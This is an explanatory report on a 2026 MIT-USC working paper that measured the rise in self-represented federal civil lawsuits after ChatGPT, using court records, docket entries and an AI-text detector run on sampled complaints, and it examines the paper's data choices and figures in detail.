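# How the MIT-USC study measured AI-generated text in federal lawsuit complaints

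## What did the study set out to measure?

People can sue or defend themselves in US federal courts without a lawyer, and for about two decades, someone did so in roughly one civil case in nine. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy (2026) studied how that share changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They also examined how the extra cases affected the courts' workload and whether complaints contained AI-written text.

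Press coverage reported two of the study's figures together. People without lawyers took part in 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, compared with a long-run level of about 11%. And 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026, which the authors rounded to "roughly one in five", contained text that a software detector classified as AI-generated. The 16.8% comes from administrative records of more than 4.5 million cases, which contain dates and codes but none of the lawsuits' text. The researchers ran the detector on only 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026.

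### How a federal civil case starts

A civil case is a lawsuit rather than a criminal prosecution. For example, a worker might sue an employer, or one company might sue another over a patent. The 94 federal trial courts, called district courts, receive about 300,000 new civil cases a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. State and local courts hear over 90% of US civil cases, under simpler rules.

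A federal lawsuit begins when the person suing, the plaintiff, files a complaint. In it, the plaintiff tells the court what happened, what law they believe the defendant broke, and what they want done about it. They also have to explain why a federal court has the power to hear the dispute.

The federal filing fee is an obstacle to suing that chatbots do not lower. It was $405 when Shah and Levy wrote, which they put at about double the median in state courts. The Northern District of New York's *Notice Regarding Fee Changes* (2023) divides this into $350 for the filing and a $55 administrative charge. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, raised the administrative charge to $61 from 1 December 2026 in its *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*, which would make the total $411 if the $350 stands. Plaintiffs who cannot afford to sue can apply for *in forma pauperis* status,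 which exempts them from the administrative charge under the U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule*.

Jurisdiction, the court's power to hear a case, is an obstacle for more than the poor. Shah and Levy describe two ways a case can qualify for federal court. It can rest on federal law, such as a civil rights statute, which lawyers call federal question jurisdiction. Or it can be between parties from different states with more than $75,000 in dispute, which is called diversity jurisdiction. An ordinary quarrel between two neighbours over a fence fits neither, however strong the claim, and has to go to a state court.

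The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* retells the New York Times story of Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota who ran into this problem. After a divorce, he sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. His first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000, well over the threshold, but the court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he submitted a neatly typed complaint that he had produced with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 additional filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed that complaint too, in a 14-page ruling. Using chatbots had improved the presentation but also given the court much more to read.

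A plaintiff who establishes jurisdiction must then meet the plausibility standard. In most state courts, a plaintiff only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about, a rule known as notice pleading. In federal court, the plaintiff has to state facts in the complaint that, if true, make the claim plausible. A plaintiff who states only that her employer fired her because of her race will probably fail, but one who describes what the manager said to her and which colleagues with worse records kept their jobs has a chance. Defendants test plausibility with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case based on the complaint alone. Shah and Levy point out that the standard also makes work for judges, who may have to rule on whether the story is plausible before anything else has happened in the case.

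### Going without a lawyer

Lawyers call a person who does all this alone a *pro se* litigant, from the Latin for "on one's own behalf". People have had the right to do this in federal civil cases since the Judiciary Act became law on 24 September 1789, the day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights to the states.

People usually go pro se because of cost, but some do so because they can't find a lawyer to take their case. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He told Law360 Pulse in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and found nobody to take the cases. He and his son drafted and filed the complaints with AI in early 2025, and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss in one of the suits.

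Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), federal judges have had to read pro se filings charitably, and they often overlook technical defects. Many districts run self-help centres, and the courts' administrative office publishes fill-in complaint forms for common types of case. Pro se litigants still do worse than people with lawyers, even when researchers compare cases of the same type in the same court. Some of that gap comes from not knowing the law, and some comes from what follows the complaint, when the litigant has to answer motions, meet procedural requirements and get evidence from the other side.

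For a long time, the share of federal civil cases filed by people without a lawyer, known as the pro se share, seemed to barely change. Shah and Levy rely on a 2020 study by Mark Gough and Emily Taylor Poppe, who put the share at about 11% from 1999 to 2018 and called it "remarkably unremarkable". Critics of the new paper dispute how steady the share was. Some published figures are also much higher, such as the ABA Journal's "about one-third", which includes appeals and probably prisoners' cases; Shah and Levy exclude prisoners. They interpret the steady share as a sign that most people did not file because they could not write a federal complaint that would survive.

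### Why count people without lawyers?

If that reading is right, a tool that writes passable complaints at almost no cost should increase the number of pro se cases. Shah and Levy explain the reasoning with a small model adapted from Gary Becker's 1965 work on what households make for themselves and what they buy.

Someone with a possible claim can drop it, hire a lawyer at a price *p*, or do the legal work alone. The lawyer's value to that person, *V*, is the improvement in the result plus the effort saved. The person hires a lawyer if *V* is at least *p*. A chatbot makes the work people do alone better and easier, which lowers *V* by some amount *a*, so people whose *V* used to lie between *p* and *p* + *a* now do the work alone. For example, if a lawyer costs $8,000 and was worth $9,000 to a plaintiff, a chatbot that lowers that value by $2,000 leads the plaintiff to proceed without a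 lawyer.

In the model's notation, the pro se share of a type of case rises by *F*(*p* + *a*) − *F*(*p*), where *F* is the distribution of *V* among people who file. For small *a*, this is roughly *a* times the density of people at the margin. The expression covers only what the authors call switchers, who would have sued anyway and now do so without a lawyer. Entrants add to the increase. They are people who previously found neither route worth the trouble, and perhaps some who didn't know they had a claim until a chatbot told them. A count of pro se cases doesn't separate the two groups, but the distinction matters a lot for how one feels about the result, because switchers cost lawyers fees, while entrants bring courts cases they would never have seen.

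The model predicts that the rise will be largest in case types where many people already managed without a lawyer and where writing the complaint is most of the work, such as civil rights or consumer credit. It predicts a small rise in patent or securities suits, where the complaint only begins a long case that needs experts. The authors found this pattern in the counts.

### Three kinds of evidence

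The paper opens with the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because it was receiving about five times the usual number. Its editor blamed language models. Federal courts have less room to respond than a magazine does, because they cannot refuse cases wholesale and only Congress can create more judgeships. Shah and Levy wanted to know whether the courts had seen a similar surge and, if so, how they were coping.

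The authors address the first half of that by counting filings in government records of non-prisoner cases going back to fiscal year 2005. The 11% and 16.8% figures come from these records, as do the breakdowns by type of case, by state, and by whether the plaintiff or the defendant lacked a lawyer.

In the second half of the study, the authors looked at what happens once a case is under way. They used the same government records to see how long cases last and how they end, and found little change in either. They also used 46 million docket entries from PACER, the federal courts' paid online records system. Docket entries are the numbered lines in a court's log that record each motion, response and order. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries per court that pro se cases generated in their first 180 days was 158% above the average from before ChatGPT. The increase came partly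 from more cases and partly from more activity within each case.

Neither set of records includes any of the text people wrote, so the paper's evidence up to this point is circumstantial. The authors concede that their results so far "fall short of being dispositive". Filings rose at about the right time, in the right kinds of case and across nearly the whole country, as one would expect if AI had made legal documents cheap. But the authors could imagine other shocks having similar effects, such as a demographic shift, a change in legal-aid funding or "a cultural moment we have not considered".

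The researchers drew 1,600 complaints from the RECAP archive, a free collection of PACER documents, and ran each one through a commercial AI-text detector made by Pangram Labs. Half of the complaints date from 2019 to 2022, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The researchers used these 800 to check the detector, which flagged one of them. After that period, the flagged share rose every year, reaching 18% in early 2026.

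The test answers a narrower question than the one the authors raised. It was worth running because the AI explanation for the surge would have been much less plausible if the detector had found almost no AI text in the later years. The detector did find AI text, which is consistent with that explanation. But the result would be the same if some other shock had sent people to court and they had then used AI because it was the most convenient writing tool. The authors do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

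The text test also differs from the filing counts because its 1,600 complaints include both pro se and lawyer-drafted ones. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a sharp critique of the paper, describes them all as filings by self-represented litigants and treats them as central to the study's data. Both claims are wrong. Pro se complaints are less common in the archive than in the courts because the people who upload documents to it tend to be attorneys, journalists and legal researchers. The authors say this is why they could not easily run the same test on pro se cases alone. Most of the complaints tested must therefore have been written by lawyers, so the 18% cannot be used as the rate among people who represent themselves.

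### The paper and its dates

Both authors are doctoral students, Shah at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Levy in economics at the University of Southern California. Their draft is dated March 2026, and its listing on SSRN, an online repository where social scientists post papers before journal publication, is dated 20 March. They evidently edited the draft after that, because a footnote links to a Reuters article from 7 April.

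The Financial Times cited the paper first. The paper drew wider attention with a New York Times article of 25 May, "Artificial Intelligence Floods Court Dockets with Home-Brewed Lawsuits", as the USC Department of Economics noted in *USC Grad Student Cited in the New York Times*. Shah's profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Anand Shah*, also lists the Washington Post, NPR and the Economist.

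No revised version appears to have come out since the March draft. In June 2026 Shah's homepage still listed the study as a working paper, and the abstract on SSRN gives the same figures as the draft. In the draft, Shah and Levy promise a firmer answer on whether people who had already filed pro se were filing more often. Their first attempt, which relied only on last names, suggested that these people were, but that new filers accounted for much more of the rise. Shah and Levy had also begun to extend the analysis to state courts, where they expect a larger effect.

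## How were the 4.5 million cases assembled and the self-represented ones identified?

Shah and Levy took their filing counts from two government sources that cover largely the same lawsuits. The Integrated Database, or IDB, has one record for each case. Table C-13, which the courts' administrative office publishes annually, has one row for each district court. Pro se cases made up about 17% of the FY2025 total in the table and about 20% in the database. The 16.8% in the headlines comes from the table.

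### One record per case, one row per court

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, publishes the IDB. District courts send their case data to the administrative office, and the Center processes the data into a single database that goes back to 1970, according to its *Integrated Database (IDB)* page. Courts supply data when a case opens and again when it ends, so the record of an open case has only the information from its filing, according to the Center's *Federal Court Cases* page.

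For each case, the data included the district, the filing date, a nature-of-suit code for the subject, and whether either side lacked a lawyer. For finished cases, it also included the end date, how the case ended and who won. It did not identify the judge. The Judicial Conference decided in 1995 to keep judges' identities out of the public files, according to *Facts about FJC's Integrated Database*, a guide by Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener.

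Table C-13, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*, is much coarser and contains only the counts described in its title. The FY2025 row for Minnesota lists 4,677 civil cases, of which 416 were prisoner petitions. Of the other 4,261, 443 were pro se. The table doesn't show what those 443 cases were about, whether the plaintiff or the defendant lacked a lawyer, or how the cases ended. Its advantage is that it is an official count that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

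The researchers needed the IDB for every analysis that depends on case details, such as type, length and outcome. They describe C-13 as mainly "a source of robustness", meaning a check on their IDB findings. But the rise from 11% to 16.8% and the yearly counts that Law360 Pulse and other outlets printed both come from C-13.

The two sources agree closely where they cover the same cases. In Vermont, the only district for which the authors give yearly IDB counts, the IDB has 1,018 pro se cases for FY2025 and C-13 has 1,019. For FY2024, the counts are 1,121 and 1,122. This suggests that the national disagreement comes mostly from the different cases the authors removed from each source, and much less from how the courts recorded who had a lawyer.

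### 4.5 million, 4.6 million and 3.7 million

The paper's case total is "more than 4.5 million" in the abstract, roughly 4.6 million in the introduction, and about 3.7 million in the data section.

The two larger totals are probably the same number rounded differently, and judging by the arithmetic, it comes from C-13. Shah and Levy report that filings in FY2025 were 31,170 above the average for FY2005 to FY2022. Their exclusions leave 247,380 filings in C-13 for FY2025, so the average must have been 216,210 a year. Eighteen years at that rate make 3.89 million cases. The three years from FY2023 to FY2025 add 705,421, for a total of just under 4.6 million.

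The 3.7 million cases (3,724,561 in the charts in the paper's appendix) are IDB records, the only cases the authors could examine one by one. This total is smaller than the 4.5 million because the authors removed mass litigation from the IDB everywhere in the country, but from C-13 in only one district. The two totals can't be added, since most of the lawsuits are in both. The authors could match the 46 million docket entries only to IDB records, because C-13 has no individual cases, although the abstract describes the entries as matched to the 4.5 million cases.

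The paper describes the 3.7 million cases as having valid filing dates, termination dates and positive durations, which would exclude every lawsuit that was still open. But the yearly counts can't have excluded open cases. Many of the cases filed in the summer of 2025 were still open at the end of that year, so a count of finished cases would fall well short for FY2025. Yet the IDB count of pro se cases for FY2025 is higher than the C-13 count, which includes open cases. The appendix charts are labeled "all filings", which fits the numbers better.

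Each of the Center's yearly files holds the cases that ended in that year, whenever they began. To collect every lawsuit filed in FY2024, a researcher has to search the files for FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, and take pending cases from the newest file. The researchers combined the files and used each case's identifier to remove duplicates.

The abstract gives the period as FY2005 to FY2026, although FY2026 had six months left to run. The data cover only the first quarter of that year, which began on 1 October. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Civil cases filed, terminated, and pending from SY 1988 to present*, the FY2026 file contains cases that ended by 31 December 2025 and cases that were pending on that day. Free Law Project notes that the Center gets new data about two months after each quarter ends, so these data would have arrived around the end of February, which fits the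 draft's March date. C-13 is published only for full years, so the study's annual series stop at FY2025.

The case records end before the newest complaints in the AI test were filed, and the paper has no filing counts for early 2026.

### Prisoners, and a category that stayed in

Shah and Levy removed cases brought by prisoners from both sources, because prisoners face different incentives and rules for suing without a lawyer. No other exclusion changes the pro se share as much. In FY2025 prisoners filed 53,781 petitions, about 90% of them pro se. Excluding those petitions lowers the pro se share of all federal civil cases that year from 30% to 17%.

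Many prisoner cases are habeas corpus petitions, in which a person in custody asks a court to decide whether the government may lawfully hold them. The authors say they excluded cases under sections 2241, 2254 and 2255 of federal law and related statutes. Section 2241 is the general habeas provision, and people in immigration detention use it to challenge their detention. But the authors' list of the 86 "non-prisoner" case types in their IDB analysis includes code 463, "Habeas Corpus – Alien Detainee".

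The courts count habeas petitions by alien detainees as prisoner cases. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit* lists them under "Prisoner Petitions", which total 53,781 for FY2025. C-13 has exactly the same total for prisoner petitions, so its non-prisoner counts must exclude the detainees. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Prisoner Petitions Filed, by Nature of Suit* also includes them, in a category that the courts began to track in 2008. The study's two series therefore use different definitions of a non-prisoner case. The 16.8% is unaffected, but every result from the IDB includes some immigration detainees.

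The authors' list mislabels one column as the average number of cases per year. The column gives 9,591 for code 463, but the courts counted only 964 such petitions in FY2021 and 327 in FY2022. The figure makes sense as a total for the eight years from FY2015 to FY2022, or about 1,200 a year. The entry for "other civil rights" has the same problem, with 114,998 cases listed when the courts counted fewer than 15,000 a year in FY2021 and FY2022.

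Including the detainee petitions, if that was a mistake, doesn't change the paper's results much. About 55% of them were pro se, which added about 650 cases a year to an IDB pro se count of around 25,000. The number of petitions rose from 432 to 2,305 in FY2025, but even if all 2,305 had been filed without a lawyer, removing them would lower the IDB's pro se share for that year only from 19.9% to 19.1%.

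Excluding code 463, which covers habeas petitions by alien detainees, would matter a great deal in an update. *Civil Filings for March 2026*, from TRAC, a research group that analyses court records, lists 9,059 of these petitions in that month alone. That is more than any other type of case, and nearly as many as in all eight years of the study's baseline. Anyone who extended the IDB series into 2026 without excluding them would be measuring a wave of immigration detention cases along with any effect of chatbots.

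### Northern Florida's 196,000 filings

When thousands of people sue over the same product, a judicial panel can send their cases to one district court for pretrial work, a process called multidistrict litigation (MDL). Shah and Levy excluded these cases because an organised campaign, often after a product recall, has little in common with one person deciding to sue.

In the IDB, the researchers dropped any case with an MDL docket number or one of the two origin codes that mark MDL cases. C-13 has no such fields, so the best they could do there was to drop an entire court, the Northern District of Florida.

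The choice of Northern Florida makes sense because the district had 196,394 of the 217,672 non-prisoner pro se cases that U.S. Courts counted nationwide in FY2020. Including the district raised the national pro se share that year from 10.1% to 52.5%. TRAC's *Civil Filings for October 2021* attributes the district's large number of lawsuits to veterans who sued 3M over allegedly defective earplugs.

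It is unlikely that nearly 200,000 veterans each wrote their own complaint. Law firms usually organise product cases on this scale, and the pro se label may result from how the court logged the claims. Northern Florida's filings went from mostly represented in FY2023 (36,464, against 12,038 pro se) to mostly pro se a year later (23,197, against 1,352 represented).

Other researchers have included the district. Michalski (2022), in a law review article, used C-13 to report that more than a quarter of non-prisoner civil cases in recent years were pro se. In the FY2021 table the article cites, U.S. Courts counted 102,605 pro se cases out of 296,898, or 35%. The table can therefore support a pro se share of about 11% or of more than a quarter, depending on whether a single Florida court is included.

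The authors excluded Northern Florida from the recent years as well as FY2020, though their footnote justifies the exclusion with the FY2020 figure alone. For FY2024, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025) lists 54,675 non-prisoner pro se cases. Subtracting Northern Florida's 23,197 gives the paper's figure of 31,478. Subtracting the district's cases also reproduces the paper's figures of 27,370 for FY2023 and 41,490 for FY2025.

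The table below gives the pro se share of non-prisoner cases under each approach.

| Fiscal year | C-13, all districts | C-13 without Northern Florida | IDB without MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52.5% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| 2022 | 13.8% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 13.6% | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 22.6% | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.7% | 16.8% | 19.9% |

Without the exclusion, the pro se share would have fallen by six percentage points in FY2025, the year of the supposed surge. The exclusion was a judgement call, but the IDB series supports the result. That series removes MDL cases one at a time, with no special treatment for Florida, and rises in the same years by similar amounts. Dropping the whole district also removed few ordinary cases. In FY2025, when the mass filings had stopped, Northern Florida had 298 pro se cases, less than 1% of the national count.

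A weakness of the C-13 approach is that it still includes mass litigation in the other 93 districts. Lawyers handle most of these cases, so they lower the pro se share even when the number of people who go to court without a lawyer stays the same. U.S. Courts counted 19,698 represented non-prisoner cases in Southern Florida in FY2023 and 6,762 in FY2024. If the FY2023 count had been as low as the FY2024 one, the national pro se share for FY2023 would have been 12.0% instead of 11.4%, a slight rise from FY2022 rather than a slight fall.

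### Who is the one without a lawyer?

The IDB identifies pro se cases with a field called PROSE, which has four values:

- 0: both sides have lawyers
- 1: the plaintiff has no lawyer
- 2: the defendant has no lawyer
- 3: neither side has a lawyer

A case counts as pro se if the value is 1, 2 or 3. The field records the situation at the start of the case, so a plaintiff who files alone and hires a lawyer two months later still counts as pro se. It also covers each side as a whole, so if six people sue together and one of them has no lawyer, the field doesn't show which one or how many were unrepresented. The totals are therefore numbers of cases, and the number of people in them could be higher or lower.

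The difference between plaintiffs and defendants matters because only plaintiffs choose to be in court. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can decide not to sue. If chatbots were encouraging people to sue, one would expect more plaintiffs without lawyers, but not necessarily more defendants without them.

Shah and Levy found that an average of 19,705 cases a year had a pro se plaintiff and a represented defendant from FY2015 to FY2022, compared with 39,167 in FY2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell 16%, from 4,650 a year to 3,896, and cases with no lawyer on either side rose from 775 to 1,081. The three groups together grew by about 19,000 cases. The plaintiff-only group grew by slightly more than that, which offset the fall in defendant-only cases.

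C-13 doesn't separate pro se plaintiffs from pro se defendants, though Law360 Pulse loosely describes its counts as lawsuits that pro se litigants filed. In FY2015, an ordinary year, C-13 counted 25,117 pro se cases. That is close to the IDB's average of 25,130 for all three groups together, and far above its average for plaintiffs. So C-13 almost certainly includes cases in which a plaintiff with a lawyer sued somebody without one. Such cases made up about 9% of pro se cases in the IDB in FY2025, and nearly 19% before ChatGPT.

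### Is the share 16.8% or 19.9%?

Both figures are correct for the cases they cover. The IDB's share is higher mainly because the authors removed more represented cases from it.

For FY2025, the IDB has 44,144 pro se cases, which are 19.92% of a total of about 221,600. C-13 has 41,490 out of 247,380, or 16.77%. About two of the three percentage points between these shares come from the IDB's smaller total, and the rest comes from its larger number of pro se cases. Mass litigation can easily explain the gap of about 25,800 between the totals. The courts received 44,363 product-liability suits in FY2025, and at most 2,402 of them were in Northern Florida, so at least about 42,000 were still in the C-13 figures used in the study. The IDB's roughly 2,650 extra pro se cases are harder to account for. Immigration detainees filed 2,305 petitions, which could make up most of the extra cases but not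 all of them.

The choice of series also changes the "before" figure, which is about 11% in C-13 and about 14% in the IDB. The share rises by about six percentage points in either series, so the finding that it went up doesn't depend on the source. Mixing the sources would be wrong. For example, comparing the IDB's 19.9% with C-13's 11% would overstate the rise by about half. The study keeps the two separate, although its opening chart shows both and the text beside it discusses only the C-13 numbers. The IDB shares appear in an appendix about Vermont, where the 19.6% given for FY2025 excludes Vermont.

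The share before ChatGPT also looks steadier in C-13 than in the IDB. In C-13 it was 12.0% in FY2012 (26,859 pro se cases, by U.S. Courts' count), 11.1% in FY2015 and 10.6% in FY2019 (25,846 cases). These three figures include Northern Florida, which made little difference before the earplug cases. "About 11%" is a fair summary, since the share stayed within a range of roughly two points. Georgetown Law's critique reports a larger change in the study's data, from 10% in 2008 to 14% in 2012. The 14% doesn't match C-13 for FY2012, so it presumably comes from the IDB line.

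In *Artificial Access to Justice*, Cohen-Sasson (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Miami, independently examined about 2.8 million filings from FY2008 to FY2025 and found that the share with a pro se plaintiff rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. These shares are close to Shah and Levy's, but Cohen-Sasson counted only plaintiffs and compared the whole periods before and after generative AI arrived, whereas Shah and Levy's 16.8% covers plaintiffs and defendants in a single year. The close match is therefore partly a coincidence, but it is still good evidence that the rise is real, because a different selection of cases also showed an increase of five to six points.

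### What "nearly doubled" describes

The Decoder reported that lawsuits without a lawyer "have nearly doubled since ChatGPT went mainstream", while Georgetown Law's critique of the same paper describes the change as a rise of 6%. The following numbers show how both descriptions came about.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | FY2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro se share, C-13 | about 11% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
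| Pro se share, IDB | about 14% | 19.9% | 1.4 |
| Pro se cases per year, C-13 | 23,210 | 41,490 | 1.8 |
| Pro se cases per year, IDB | 25,130 | 44,144 | 1.8 |
| Cases per year with only the plaintiff pro se, IDB | 19,705 | 39,167 | 2.0 |

"Nearly doubled" fits the last row best, and Shah and Levy use the word "doubling" there. They also call the C-13 count "almost double" its earlier average, which somewhat overstates an increase of 79%. No version of the share has come close to doubling. Georgetown Law's 6% refers to the rise from 11% to 17%, which is six percentage points, or a relative increase of about half.

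The number of pro se cases grew faster than their share of all cases, partly because each added pro se case also raises the total. Suppose a court gets 100 cases, 11 of them pro se. If the pro se cases double to 22 and nothing else changes, the total rises to 111 and the pro se share is just under 20%, not 22%. The other reason is that represented cases also grew. The study calls these "essentially constant", but its C-13 figures imply a rise from about 193,000 a year to 205,890, or nearly 7%. Pro se cases made up 59% of the growth in total filings, and represented cases made up the other 41%.

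Mass litigation also affects this split. In South Carolina, represented non-prisoner cases rose from 6,179 in FY2024 to 13,145 in FY2025. That increase of almost 7,000 is more than half of the national rise in represented cases over the earlier average. If it came from a mass lawsuit, pro se cases accounted for more than 59% of the ordinary growth in filings.

Comparisons described as "since ChatGPT" use a "before" figure averaged over many years, not the level just before ChatGPT's release. The average covers 18 years for C-13 and eight for the IDB's split between plaintiffs and defendants. C-13 already listed 27,370 pro se cases for FY2023, which began two months before the release. That was well above the long-run average of 23,210. The count then rose by 52% from FY2023 to FY2025.

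## What were the 46 million docket entries used for?

Shah and Levy used the docket entries to measure how much happened in each case after it began. A count of lawsuits can't show this, because a case with three documents and a case with three hundred each count as one. The entries are metadata (records about documents), and Shah and Levy did not use them to detect AI text.

Many courts publish new docket entries through RSS feeds, lists of updates that software can collect for free. According to LLRX's *RSS Feeds, PACER, and the Fight for Access to Federal Docket Information* (2020), each item gives the case's name and number, the date, and a generic type such as "Order". It also links to the document, which costs 10 cents a page, up to $3. LLRX cites an expert estimate that buying every document in PACER would cost over $1 billion, so researchers doing a study of this size have good reason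 to count entries instead of reading documents.

### Which courts the entries cover

Some district courts include every entry in their feeds, while others include only certain types or have no feed. Free Law Project's *Docket Alerts for PACER* lists Minnesota's feed as containing only orders and Northern Iowa's only motions. A count of entries from Minnesota's feed would therefore miss everything the parties filed.

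Shah and Levy therefore limited this part of the study to the 54 of 94 districts with full feeds, where they matched the entries to the case records at a rate of 99.8%.

The researchers put the 54 courts' coverage at about 80%, but in one place this is a share of non-prisoner pro se filings and in another a share of all non-prisoner civil cases. Their other results suggest a lower figure for pro se filings. In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases generated about 2,650 entries per court, at 23.3 entries per case, which works out to about 114 cases per court, or 6,100 in all 54. The Integrated Database has about 11,000 pro se cases for an average quarter of FY2025, so the 54 courts would have had about 55% of them. Adding up the paper's district counts for the courts that Free Law Project lists as having full feeds gives a similar share, about 59%.

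The courts without full feeds include Northern Georgia and Southern New York, which had the second and third most pro se filings in FY2025 by the paper's counts. Activity inside cases may have risen just as much there, but these data can't show it.

The data also have a gap in the last quarter of 2024, mainly in cases with lawyers, which makes those cases look less active than they were. The authors say the data were complete again by the first quarter of 2025, so the gap doesn't affect the comparisons below, which use the second quarter.

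### Why recent cases can look faster than they are

Many recent cases were still open when the case records ended, which statisticians call right-censoring. This distorts comparisons of old and new cases that include only finished ones.

Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with two equally common types of case, one that takes 6 months and one that takes 18. Among cases filed many years ago, both types have ended, and the average length is 12 months. Among cases filed in early 2025, only the 6-month ones have ended, so the average is 6 months. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that the courts had become twice as fast. Comparing docket entries per case would be misleading in the same way if short cases have fewer entries.

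The authors' remedy is to choose a window of *W* days and keep only the cases filed at least *W* days before the data end. They then compare what happened within the first *W* days of each case. In the example, a six-month window would show that half of the cases ended in time, whichever year they began. The authors write the share of cases that ended within *t* days as

*Ĝ*(*t*; *W*) = Σ 1{*Rᵢ* ≥ *W*, *Tᵢ* ≤ *t*} / Σ 1{*Rᵢ* ≥ *W*}, for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *W*.

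Here *Rᵢ* is the number of days from the filing of case *i* to the end of 2025, and *Tᵢ* is the number of days the case lasted. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the conditions inside the braces are true and 0 otherwise, so each sum is a count of cases. The bottom sum counts the cases that the researchers could follow for at least *W* days, and the top sum counts how many of those ended within *t* days. If the researchers could follow 1,000 cases for at least 180 days and 350 of them ended within that time, then *Ĝ*(180; 180) is 35%.

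An open case counts toward the sum in the denominator but not the one in the numerator. The method therefore works only if open cases stay in the data, which is another reason to doubt the paper's description of its sample as finished cases.

A longer window *W* shows more of each case but excludes the newest cases, which are the most likely to involve AI. The main results use 180 days, which makes the second quarter of 2025 the last full quarter. The researchers also tried windows of 90, 270 and 365 days, the last of which excludes every case filed in 2025.

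### More cases, and more activity in each

The table compares the average before ChatGPT with the second quarter of 2025. All the figures count entries from the first 180 days of a case.

| Docket entries | Before ChatGPT | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Per represented case | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Per court, from pro se cases | about 1,030 | about 2,650 | +158% |

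Entries per court rose by 158%, to 2.58 times their earlier level. Entries per pro se case rose by 38%, so the number of pro se cases per court must have risen by about 87%, since 1.38 × 1.87 is 2.58. Most of the increase therefore came from additional cases, which the filing counts had already shown.

Activity within a case rose by 38%. The 158% figure also includes the rise in the number of cases. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* counted the extra cases twice by reporting the 158% as a rise in activity within cases, on top of the rise in their number. The mistake is understandable, because the paper's abstract introduces the 158% with the words "intra-case activity is up".

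The paper also gives an average increase of 64% in entries per court for the last quarter of 2022 through the second quarter of 2025. The authors say this understates the change because the effects "don't begin until 2025". That can't be true of entries per court, because even if both quarters of 2025 were 158% above the old average, the nine quarters before them must have averaged about 43% above it to produce the 64% figure. The remark makes more sense if it refers to entries per case.

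Activity per case rose mostly in the study's "simple" case types, such as civil rights and employment, where going without a lawyer was already relatively common. Pro se cases of these types went from an average of 16.4 docket entries to 24.3. In "complex" types, such as patents and insurance, the average rose only from 19.0 to 19.2. A change in the mix of simple and complex cases can't explain the overall rise, because simple cases made up about 80% of pro se cases in both periods.

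Shah and Levy read this pattern as a sign that AI helped people write more once they were in court. Activity also rose in cases where everyone had a lawyer, and the authors suggest that lawyers were using AI too. But something unrelated to AI, such as a change in how courts log events, could have increased the number of entries in all cases. If such a change caused the 23% rise in represented cases, the extra growth in pro se cases is only about 12%. It isn't possible to tell from the entries which explanation is right.

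### Case length and outcomes

The courts didn't take noticeably longer to finish pro se cases. The share that ended within 180 days fell during the pandemic and recovered after mid-2021. For cases filed from FY2023 to FY2025, the share was within its FY2015 to FY2019 range. The pattern was generally the same for the 90-day and 365-day windows, and for represented cases.

This is good evidence that the courts kept up with the early part of the surge, but weaker evidence about 2025, when filings were highest. A backlog might first delay cases that take a year or more, and the study couldn't follow any case filed in 2025 for that long.

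The courts' published statistics aren't much help here. In U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median time to finish a civil case rose from 8.1 months in the year ending June 2024 to 22.5 months a year later, then fell to 6.9. In the year of the increase, the number of pending civil cases more than three years old fell from 261,163 to 124,112. The courts had probably closed a large block of old lawsuits, which raised the median. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by grouping cases by start date instead of end date.

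Outcomes also changed little. The following percentages cover pro se cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Pro se side clearly lost | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se side clearly won | under 1% | under 1% |

The authors expected cheaper filing to bring in weaker cases but found little sign of this. However, only about a third of pro se cases ended within 180 days, so the table leaves out most of them, including nearly all that went to trial. Other research on individual complaints, described by Law360 Pulse, found that judges dismissed those with signs of AI text more often than the rest.

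Georgetown Law's critique makes the opposite point, that fewer losses and more settlements weaken the case for calling pro se litigants a burden. But losses may have fallen because the mix of cases changed. The table includes pro se defendants as well as pro se plaintiffs, and the share of pro se cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer had roughly halved. Defendants without lawyers often lose quickly, for example by default when they never respond. With such cases making up a smaller share of the total, the share of losses would fall even if nobody's chances had improved.

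### How much extra work was it?

When the number of cases grows, courts can have much more work even if the percentages stay stable. Before ChatGPT, about 2,000 pro se cases per quarter ended within 180 days, and by the second quarter of 2025 more than 4,000 did. Dismissals by judges rose from roughly 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500. The courts handled about twice as many of these cases at the same speed, with no added judgeships.

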